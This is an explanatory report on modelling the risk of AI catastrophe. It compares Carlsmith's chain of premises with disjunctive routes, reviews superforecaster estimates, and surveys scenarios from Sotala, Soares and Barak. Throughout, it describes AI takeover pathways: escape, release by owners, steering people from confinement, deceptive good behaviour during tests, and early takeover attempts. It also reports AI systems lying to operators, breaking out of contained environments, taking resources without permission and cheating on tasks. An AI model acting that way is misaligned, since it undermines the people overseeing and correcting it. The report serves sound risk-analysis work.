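# One chain of premises or several routes: how to model the risk of AI catastrophe

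## What is the difference between a chain of premises and a set of routes?

An estimate of AI risk is a judgment of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe for humanity, usually by some date. There are no past cases to calculate this from, so forecasters break the catastrophe into smaller events, judge the probability of each, and combine the answers. To combine them, forecasters have to decide how the events relate to each other, and the two basic ways of relating them can give very different totals.

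A *conjunctive* model of AI risk lists conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. For example, an AI system seizes power in pursuit of goals its makers never intended only if somebody builds a strong enough system, the system tries to seize power, and nobody stops it. A *disjunctive* model lists separate dangers, any one of which would be enough, such as an AI takeover, a pandemic that someone designed with AI help, and a war between powers armed with AI. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the joint occurrence of six conditions, while the AI researcher Nate Soares treats it as the result of any of several.

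Invented numbers make the difference plain. For the conjunctive model, suppose the three probabilities are these:

- Somebody builds a system capable of seizing power: 50 percent.
- Given that such a system exists, it tries to seize power: 40 percent.
- Given that it exists and tries, nobody stops it: 20 percent.

The probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent. A chain's probability can never exceed the smallest number in it, because multiplying by a number below one shrinks the result. Adding steps also lowers the probability, even when each step is very likely. Seven steps at 90 percent each give only 48 percent.

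A disjunctive model could combine that 4 percent with a 3 percent chance of the pandemic and a 2 percent chance of the war. The probability that at least one of them happens is between 4 percent, the figure for the most likely danger, and 9 percent, the sum of all three. It reaches 9 percent only if no two ever happen together. The exact figure depends on how much the dangers overlap, and the rules for calculating it come later.

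Adding a condition to a chain can never raise the total, so a forecaster who forgets one will estimate the risk too high. Forgetting a danger in a set of routes has the opposite effect, because adding a danger can never lower the total. Leonard Dung concludes in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that a single chain gives only a lower bound on the overall risk from AI, since the catastrophe might happen some other way.

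### When one step changes the odds of the next

Most of the difficulty in a chain lies in the word "given". The *conditional probability* of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened, and it can be a long way from the probability of B taken alone. For three conditions the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The English murder trial of Sally Clark is the standard warning against dropping the "given". A jury convicted Clark of murdering her two infants, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003. At the trial, a medical expert, Roy Meadow, testified that the chance of two deaths from sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure rested on a study that put the chance of one such death at 1 in 8,543 for households with none of three leading risk factors: a smoker, no earned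 income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. Squaring 1 in 8,543 gives about 1 in 73 million.

In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal, the statistician Philip Dawid explained that the squaring is right only if the second baby's risk stays at 1 in 8,543 after the first baby has died. That is hard to believe, because two babies in one family share genes and a home, and some of what they share may predispose them both to sudden death in ways the study never measured. The first baby's death makes it more likely that such a factor is present, which raises the second baby's risk. Dawid rejected the defence that independence is a reasonable default when one knows nothing further; he called it an extreme position that needs its own justification. In its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the Royal Statistical Society called the calculation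 invalid and added that the error almost certainly worked against the defendant.

*Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) shows how large such an error can be. It discusses a British study of 6,373 cases in which a family had already lost one baby to SIDS. The risk in the general population was about 1 in 1,300, so one would expect about five second deaths if a first death made no difference, but there were 18. The families' high rates of smoking, drug use and unemployment explain the excess. A first death is more likely in a high-risk family, so families with a first death are disproportionately high-risk.

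The same paper isolates this effect in a simulation. Campbell and colleagues grouped imaginary families by their number of risk factors and assumed that, within each group, one death did not change the chance of another. Across the whole population, there were 0.69 first deaths per thousand births and 1.47 second deaths per thousand, roughly double. The second rate was higher because a first death was evidence that a family had more risk factors.

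Forecasters can make the same mistake with chains about AI. If a dangerous system passes its developer's tests, the next safeguard is probably weaker than one would have guessed beforehand, because the failure is some evidence about the developer. The third condition in the invented chain, for example, is that nobody stops the system. A forecaster thinking about today's misbehaving software might say that people fail to stop it 5 percent of the time, but the condition concerns a system already strong enough to seize power and already trying. Using 5 percent instead of 20 lowers the total from 4 percent to 1, only because the forecaster answered the wrong question. Earlier events can also make later conditions less likely, since a clumsy early attempt at a takeover might frighten governments into guarding against the next one.

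Multiplying probabilities is still valid. The rule above holds whether or not the conditions are independent, as long as the probabilities are conditional. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast built as a long product of probabilities, names two ways such a product can mislead: using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones are needed, and leaving out parallel paths to the same outcome. Its authors believe they made neither mistake.

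### Routes made of links

A model that leaves out parallel paths has the wrong structure, and estimating its individual numbers more carefully won't fix that. The usual remedy is to combine chains and routes in one model. The EA Forum entry describes a pure chain and a pure set of routes as simplifications, since a real disaster might follow if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

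A realistic model of AI catastrophe therefore tends to have several *routes*, each a causal path from AI to the catastrophe. A route consists of *links*, steps whose probabilities are conditional on the steps before them. When a route is written as an argument, its links become premises. We multiply the probabilities of the links along each route, then combine the results for all the routes. The invented example above already had this form, because the 4 percent for an AI takeover came from a chain of three links. The 3 percent for the pandemic and the 2 percent for the war would need chains of their own before anyone had reason to trust them.

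Engineers have long drawn models like this as fault trees. The analyst writes the failure at the top of the page and works downwards, asking at each point which immediate events would produce the one above. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events of which one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for the case in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Near the top stand six conditions under AND gates:

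- superintelligence by way of self-improvement is possible at all;
- humans build the "seed" AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

At that level, the model is a chain. Further down it branches, because different kinds of project could build the seed AI and any one of them would be enough. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Despite its branches, the tree covers only one route in the sense used here. A tree for AI catastrophe in general would use an OR gate to join theirs with trees for misuse, war and other routes.

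Even a single route can look like a chain of premises or a set of routes, depending on how many projects are counted. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that disaster from any particular project to build general AI is conjunctive and fairly unlikely, while disaster from all such projects over time is disjunctive and a good deal likelier. If twenty projects each independently carried a 1 percent risk, their combined risk would be about 18 percent. Real projects copy each other's methods, so the true figure would differ, but a forecaster who considers only one laboratory can easily miss how risk accumulates across projects.

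The choice between one chain and several routes affects both the total risk estimate and whose judgement is relevant. A machine-learning researcher may know a great deal about whether a system would try to seize power but very little about whether a new virus would spread, or how a nuclear-armed state behaves when it thinks it is about to lose. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls it foolhardy to imagine that a single analyst could survey every fault of a complex system, and it covers engineered systems, which are presumably easier to survey than the routes to an AI catastrophe.

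### What counts as catastrophe, and by when

The same handbook instructs the analyst to define the event at the top of the tree before drawing the rest. For a crewed rocket that event could be the loss of the vehicle, the loss of the crew or the loss of the mission, and NASA warns that each would probably produce a different tree for the very same flight. In AI risk the event at the top is the *endpoint*, the outcome whose probability the forecaster is trying to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent ones:

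- *Extinction*: no living human beings remain.
- *Irreversible collapse*: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent disempowerment*: people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back.

A catastrophe is lesser if humanity can recover from it. Even an event that killed billions of people would count as lesser if the survivors could rebuild and still governed themselves.

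Many writers call the permanent outcomes *existential catastrophes*. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales adopts Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", with human extinction as the paradigm case. But writers differ on what the term covers. Barrett and Baum assume in their model, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of human influence as existential even if everyone stays alive and comfortable. If machines ran the world permanently and treated people kindly, that would not be a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's model, but it could be one by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition.

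The choice of endpoint also changes the shape of the model. A more severe endpoint adds a premise to the chain, because the modeler has to explain why the disaster is final. This is hard for extinction, because the explanation has to cover people scattered across the planet, some of whom depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A broader endpoint allows more routes. Permanent disempowerment could happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another to AI, without any disaster along the way. A model that counts only extinction may leave out that route.

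Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance that humanity would then avoid all three permanent endpoints. The probability of an existential outcome through catastrophe is then 2 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this omits existential outcomes that arrive without any such catastrophe, most obviously through gradual disempowerment. If the forecaster gives those 1 percent, the existential total is 3 percent. If the forecaster also thinks that one such catastrophe in twenty would end in extinction, and sees no other way for AI to cause extinction, the probability of extinction is 0.5 percent. The forecaster could honestly give "the risk from AI" as 10, 3 or 0.5 percent, depending on which outcome is meant.

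Leaving out a forecast's end date causes as much confusion. A steady risk of 0.3 percent a year comes to about 3 percent over a decade and 26 percent over a century, so two forecasters could hold the same view and report numbers almost nine times apart. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a probability of more than 10 percent for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. That is a different risk from extinction by 2100, or from any AI disaster this century.

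## What does the best-known chain estimate, and what does it leave out?

The best-known chain of premises about AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith wrote in 2021 as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well enough would have a reason to gain and keep it. Unlike the radioactive waste from a nuclear meltdown, a capable AI system with the wrong goals might resist the people trying to contain it, and humans could permanently lose control of their future.

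### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
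- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the second property without the third, because it plans its moves but models only the game. An APS system can be several programs working together. One might propose business plans, another predict their earnings and a third check whether they are legal. Together they could run a company's strategy, even if none of them could do so alone.

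Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises about what will be true by 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
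4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5.

For the first premise, Carlsmith relied on forecasts available in 2021. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated a probability of more than 65 percent for "transformative" AI by 2070, and the median forecast for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2038. He thought a probability below 10 percent would be "weirdly confident".

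The second premise uses "incentives" in an unusual sense. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, Carlsmith would say there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, a developer who wants a machine that can do research might find that the cheapest one to build is also a strategic planner. Carlsmith leaves a 20 percent chance that specialised tools without these properties will handle most tasks instead.

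The third premise is that it will be much harder to build AI systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy. Developers choose systems largely by watching how they behave. A system that behaves well in tests might have the goals its developers intended, or it might have other goals and behave well in order to be deployed. If developers punish it for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. Carlsmith still thinks the premise is more likely false than true, because this kind of deception requires a particular pattern of motives, developers will probably be looking for it, and ordinary testing should expose many other problems. A system also needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, which people can partly control.

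The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expects *warning shots*, failed attempts by earlier and weaker systems to seize power, before any damage on that scale. The fourth premise is true only if people respond to these inadequately. He fears they will, because competition pushes cautious companies to follow reckless ones and because a patch can hide a fault without removing it. He gives climate change as an example of a problem that governments have understood for decades without solving.

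Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40 percent because humanity could recover even then. People would have better defences than in 2021, including AI systems that do what their owners want, and misaligned systems might get in each other's way. A bad enough accident could also lead governments to ban whole classes of machine. He doesn't assume that one AI takes over the world, since many competing systems could collectively shut humans out. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in how the world runs today, even though no single person or institution rules it.

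Carlsmith says he thought least about the sixth premise, which would be false if the AI systems that took over went on to make a good future. He does not rule that out. He also thinks humans may one day be right to share power with AI, but he wants them to choose to do so.

### How firmly Carlsmith holds the number

Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and high-end estimates for the premises gave about 40 percent. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises: 65 percent that APS systems become feasible, 35 percent that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20 percent that deployed systems then disempower humanity catastrophically. This again gives about 5 percent, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking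 in six steps.

Other writers divide the same route into different premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists "situational awareness" as a separate precondition, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith has no separate premise for this. Someone who estimated the risk from the 2023 list would therefore multiply different probabilities, even for the same disaster.

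In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives only the new total. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, the product would be only 9.9 percent. So he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to takeovers that the six premises don't cover. Faster progress in AI may have made the first premise more likely, but that alone can't explain the whole revision.

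### What the superforecasters made of it

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the report reviewed by *superforecasters*, generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. The foundation was paying for a review of its own employee's work, but the reviews were not flattering.

The superforecasters first worked individually, writing reviews and giving a probability for each premise. Their survey was nearly the same as one that earlier reviewers had completed, but added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged tendency of long chains of premises to produce probabilities that are too low. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and more superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in May 2023,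 Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast on each question.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
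| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave a 42 percent chance to the first half of the chain, in which dangerous systems are feasible, in demand and much easier to build than safe ones. This was twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. They were more optimistic than he was only about what would happen next. Given such a world, his figures for the last three premises multiply to 25 percent and theirs to 0.5 percent, about fifty times lower.

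Combining the superforecasters' first three figures with Carlsmith's last three would give about 10 percent, while combining his first three with their last three would give 0.1 percent.

Most of the gap comes from the fifth premise, which concerns whether humanity would be permanently disempowered after AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power nobody meant them to have. The superforecasters put the probability at 5%, and Carlsmith put it at 40%. They disagree largely about how well governments and companies would handle an emergency and how hard the AI systems would be to beat.

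The sixth premise differs from the others because a forecaster could know exactly what happened to humanity and still not know whether to call it an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers it substantially an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95 percent for this premise, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, still a tenth of his.

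The superforecasters also gave a probability for all six premises being true together, and the median answer was 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians. Nobody need have multiplied badly for this to happen, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
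|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4 percent, but the median forecaster puts the risk at 9 percent. If C had answered 50 percent twice, multiplying the medians would instead overestimate the risk, giving 25 percent while the median product stayed at 9. Taking a median for each premise loses the information about which forecasters were optimistic about which premises. Forecasters may also give an overall figure that differs from their own product, because they trust their direct judgement more or because they didn't assume the earlier premises were true when judging the later ones. We can't tell these explanations apart from the aggregate alone. The 1 percent is the better summary of what the superforecasters believed about the whole chain, and the 0.2 percent is useful mainly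 for seeing where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

The superforecasters also answered two questions that did not use the six premises. They gave a 40 percent probability to AGI by 2070 and, if AGI came by then, a 6 percent probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying those gives 2.4 percent, which is higher than their figure for Carlsmith's chain but has an end date 130 years later. They also gave an 80 percent probability to APS systems by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The two terms are defined differently, so both answers can be right, though Carlsmith doubted whether the difference justified so large a gap.

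He moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters' after reading their reviews. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their estimates alone on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

Twelve earlier reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, used the same six premises but reached overall estimates ranging from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. They also doubted different premises. The philosopher David Wallace gave only 10 percent to the first premise. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, gave 75 percent to the first but 0.1 percent to the third. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 95 percent to the fifth premise and 65 percent to the whole argument. All three used the same conjunctive model, so the choice between one chain and several routes can't explain these differences.

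### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

The developments most visible outside AI companies concern the first premise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". His company sells such models, and being superhuman at many things doesn't establish all three APS properties. Still, a forecaster who gave the first premise 65 percent in 2021 would have reason to give a higher figure now.

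Treating the first premise as certain would raise Carlsmith's original estimate only from 5 percent to 8 percent, and the product of the superforecasters' medians only from 0.2 percent to about 0.3 percent. The two sides would be almost as far apart as before, because they disagree mainly about the last three premises.

Axios also describes the fear that an AI could help build far stronger versions of itself before people understand them. This is most relevant to the fifth premise. Carlsmith does not assume that AI will improve itself this way, but he argues that very rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them.

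When AI systems lie to their operators, break out of contained environments or take resources without permission, this is evidence that developers' methods don't reliably produce safe systems, which raises the probability of the third premise. But each incident also gives people a chance to fix the problem before a trillion-dollar disaster, which could lower the probability of the fourth. A forecaster therefore needs to know how developers and governments responded as well as what the system did. A later period without detected incidents is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at judging which attempts people would detect.

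### The routes outside the chain

Carlsmith's estimate covers only scenarios that center on misaligned power-seeking. Near the beginning, he calls this "a very specific type of worry" and says there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about other existential catastrophes. He repeats the restriction beside his final calculation and gives two examples of what it excludes: AI systems that "empower human actors in the wrong ways", and misaligned systems that cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

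The six premises don't cover every takeover by power-seeking AI. A company might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates from his premises lower bounds on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two to his own estimate. That addition doesn't cover misuse, war or any other route without misaligned power-seeking.

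He concentrates on power-seeking because an AI system that malfunctions without seeking power won't fight the people who try to switch it off. It can still do a lot of harm, but it is harder to see why they would fail to stop it in time. This is a good argument for setting aside ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one for setting aside misuse or war, where people can supply the resistance. Someone who releases an engineered virus will try to evade the police, and a government at war will protect its weapons from anyone trying to disable them.

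Three of the omitted routes each have their own section later in this report. Each can happen even if the third premise is false and developers find it easy to build AI that does what its owners want. Some versions can happen even if an earlier premise is false.

| Route | Where it leaves the chain | What replaces misaligned power-seeking | Does it need premise 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon misuse | Premise 1, if a tool that makes no plans of its own is enough; otherwise premise 3 | A person wants to cause a pandemic and the AI helps as asked | No. The pandemic does the damage without any AI gaining power |
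| Conflict between powers | Premise 1, if a state attacks to stop a rival from building such a system; otherwise premise 3 | Leaders order the attacks, or fear of a rival's AI drives them to war | No. Humans may stay in command throughout |
| Gradual disempowerment | Premise 2, if specialised tools can replace people well enough; otherwise premise 3 | People and institutions hand over work and decisions because it pays | Only its result, the permanent loss of human power |

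Gradual disempowerment is the closest of the three to Carlsmith's chain, because it also ends with humanity disempowered, but by another path. One of the earlier reviewers, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to a similar possibility, that humans give AI systems power voluntarily. Humanity can then end up disempowered even if the fourth premise fails completely, with no trillion-dollar disaster and no unintended seizure of power. Carlsmith's model also counts as safe the 20 percent chance of a world with little incentive to build APS systems. That world might still be at risk of gradual disempowerment, because an economy of specialised tools could also leave people with little to do and little influence.

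The boundary between Carlsmith's chain and misuse depends on whose aim the disaster serves. Carlsmith lists biological weapons among the means a misaligned system might use against humanity, so his chain can include a pandemic that such a system starts in order to gain power, but not one started by a person who wants to kill people and designs the same virus with the system's help. Adding an estimate for "AI-enabled pandemics" to Carlsmith's figure could therefore count some disasters twice. The routes can also affect each other's odds. One anonymous reviewer complained that the framing neglects correlations between catastrophe from misuse and catastrophe from misaligned AI, and thought that misuse might provide the warnings that lead people to correct course.

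Carlsmith's original figures imply a 79 percent chance that at least one of the first three premises is false. His chain assigns no risk to those futures, but the other routes remain open in many of them. If the other routes carried a combined risk of just 3 percent in those futures, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add 2.4 percentage points to the total, nearly half of his original estimate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster among the twelve reviewers, put the probability of catastrophe at 30 percent through Carlsmith's argument and the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by any means at 35 to 40 percent. By his estimates, everything outside the chain added five to ten percentage points.

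The 5 percent is therefore an estimate for one route, with one endpoint and one end date. If Carlsmith judged every link correctly, the risk from AI as a whole is at least 5 percent, but it could be lower if he rated some links too high. Dung's point that a chain gives a lower bound accounts only for missing routes. Suppose the superforecasters' 1 percent is right for Carlsmith's chain and all the other routes have a combined risk of 2 percent. The total is then at most 3 percent, even though it includes every route that Carlsmith left out.

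## What do writers mean when they call AI catastrophe disjunctive?

Writers use "disjunctive" for two views, either of which could lead a forecaster to think Carlsmith's 5 percent is too low. One is that AI systems could seize power in more ways than he allowed for. The other is that AI could cause a catastrophe without seizing power. People can hold one view without the other. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world in our lifetimes above 90 percent. He leaves misuse out of that figure because he expects it to be much more manageable if humanity gets through everything else. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, expects that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a combination of smaller economic, political and security failures rather than a single event.

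Extra ways for AI to take over raise the probability of steps already in the forecaster's chain, while extra routes to catastrophe need separate chains.

### Many ways for a takeover to happen

Critics of the takeover story have long complained that it needs a whole series of events. The AI has to escape, then become powerful enough to win, then do it all before anyone notices. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that the steps have alternatives. He described four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

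- *Hardware overhang*: computers improve faster than software, so whoever finds the right algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of AIs.
- *Speed explosion*: AI designs faster computers, runs on them, and designs the next generation sooner.
- *Intelligence explosion*: AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.
- *Gradual shift*: businesses automate one task after another to save money, until AI systems run large parts of society.

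These can also combine, since an AI that had slowly accumulated power might then find a way to make itself much smarter.

Sotala later extended the analysis to other steps and summarized the result in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*.

| Step | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How much power AI gains | Decisive (enough for world domination) or major (enough for a global catastrophe) |
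| Where its capability comes from | One system improving quickly, many systems improving together, a few crucial skills, or a gradual shift of power |
| How it becomes free to act | It escapes, people release it, or it stays confined while people do what it advises |
| How many systems are involved | One or several |

The crucial skills include biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI that was good enough at one of these could be dangerous without being superhuman at everything. As Sotala points out, a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war. How much skill an AI would need depends on the defences it faces, so it would have to know more about biological weapons to threaten a world that was well prepared for pandemics.

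The AI might not have to escape, either. Its owners could release it to beat a competitor, because they trust it, because they think confining it is wrong, or because they are dying and hope it can save them. It could even gain influence while remaining an adviser, since managers would not want to risk their jobs by ignoring an AI that had never given bad advice.

Sotala also questions the assumption that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure to win. If two AIs are preparing to take over, each has a reason to move before the other, even when its chances are poor. Several weak systems might therefore attack early and do enormous damage before people contained them.

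Such alternatives can matter a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a hostile AI a 30 percent chance of escaping and assumes it can't get free any other way. The forecaster then realizes there is also a 30 percent chance that its owners release it and a 20 percent chance that it controls them from confinement. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 61 percent, which roughly doubles the risk from the whole chain.

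Escape by any of these routes leads to catastrophe only if the other premises also hold. It is harmless if the AI has no aims that conflict with ours. Sotala warns that blocking one pathway is not enough. This is true of guarding against escape, but a developer who could reliably give AI safe goals would block most of the pathways at once. His analysis has the same structure as Barrett and Baum's fault tree, with alternatives underneath conditions that must all be met.

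We also can't simply add Sotala's alternatives to Carlsmith's 5 percent, because Carlsmith's premises already cover most of them. Sotala agrees with the critics that very specific stories carry too many details, but Carlsmith's premises are broad. The fourth leaves open how the AI systems get free, and the fifth covers a takeover by many systems as well as by one. Most of Sotala's list is more useful as a reminder of what to consider when estimating the probabilities of those premises.

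Some of the disjunctive argument also concerns disasters less severe than an existential catastrophe. Sotala counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, and an AI needs only a "major" advantage to cause that many. He thinks such a disaster could make an existential one more likely by throwing governments and other institutions into turmoil, but that would take further steps.

### Many things that have to go right

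Soares, who also disputes Carlsmith's individual figures, gets to a disjunctive model from the other end. He lists what humanity needs in order to survive, in three groups:

- *The state of the world*: there is some way to use the first powerful AI that prevents other people's AI from destroying the world, a leading developer knows of it and has time to carry it out safely, and no government wrecks the attempt.
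- *The technical work*: researchers spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a powerful AI to study.
- *The organisations*: the teams that build the AI care about safety in the right ways, can tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and don't leak the technology.

If survival needs everything on the list, any single failure is enough for catastrophe. Say the chance that the state of the world is favourable is 60 percent. Given that, the chance that the technical work succeeds is 50 percent, and given both, the chance that the organisations behave well is 70 percent. Humanity then survives with a probability of 21 percent, although none of the three numbers is especially gloomy. (These are invented. Soares gives no probabilities for the items and calls the whole thing a toy model.)

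He anticipates the objection that the problems on his list are correlated. A world that can solve one of them is probably more competent than we thought, so it is more likely to solve the others. He therefore thinks the true chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem, and that adding problems to the list can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he doesn't think that chance is large, mainly because of the American response to COVID-19, when by his account the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

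A commenter on the post, titotal, found a more serious gap. Soares assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but doesn't list this as a premise. If people could beat such an AI, humanity could survive even if one item on the list failed. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems right, since Go has fixed rules and the program could practise repeatedly without anyone trying to shut it down. This disagreement is about Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 5 percent.

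Some items on the list may also be nearly certain, and such items make the list longer without adding much risk. The forum post that distinguished a single AI project from all of them together notes that people who work on safety are already part of AI development. It puts another item, that AI can be used in some way to protect the world, above 95 percent if the rest go well.

The same post applies numbers to its own argument. For the first project to build general AI, its author estimates four conditions, each given the ones before:

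- the AI has goals that would give it a reason to take over if they were the wrong ones: 35 percent;
- its developers fail to align it: 25 percent;
- it gets access to the outside world: 75 percent;
- it is powerful enough to cause doom: 80 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Even the figures the author would accept after some bad news (65, 85, 85 and 95 percent) give 45 percent, so humanity would still be more likely than not to survive the first project. The author's total for all projects over time is about 25 percent.

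That total depends on the risk falling over time. If every project independently carried the same 5.25 percent risk, six projects would push the total past 25 percent, and fifty would bring it to 93 percent. The author expects developers to get better at aligning and monitoring AI, partly with the help of earlier systems, and expects projects largely to succeed or fail together. Someone who thinks safety methods will stop working as systems get stronger should give a much higher total, even if they agree about the first project.

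### Routes that need no takeover

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an early list of routes with four categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives these as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Only the rogue AI category is clearly about takeover. The same paper mentions two lists by other writers, one made up of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another that separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones.

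Hendrycks's categories overlap. A race between companies could lead a careless one to release a system that goes rogue, and that single disaster would belong to three of the four. A race often makes another route more likely, so a modeler has to decide whether to treat it as a route or as a common cause of several.

Barak has a more recent list, written in July 2026. He works at Harvard and OpenAI but speaks for neither. He asks how AI could turn out very badly for the United States or for humanity in the next decade or so, and describes five families of scenario:

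- people use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack;
- misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a massive scale;
- a few people take control of a democratic country, through extreme wealth or by using AI to do the work of an authoritarian state;
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian countries;
- a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and no single one is to blame.

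Barak's list is longer partly because he includes a broader range of outcomes. A democracy could become a dictatorship without humanity losing its future, so some of his scenarios wouldn't count as existential catastrophes.

He thinks the takeover scenarios are less likely than they once seemed, because of how current AI models misbehave. They cheat or ignore obvious limits to finish a task, but they generally don't pretend to do it while secretly working towards something unrelated. He accepts that this could change and that hidden scheming is hard to test for. This is some evidence against the takeover route, but current models may not yet have much chance of succeeding at a takeover, and he works for a company that sells them.

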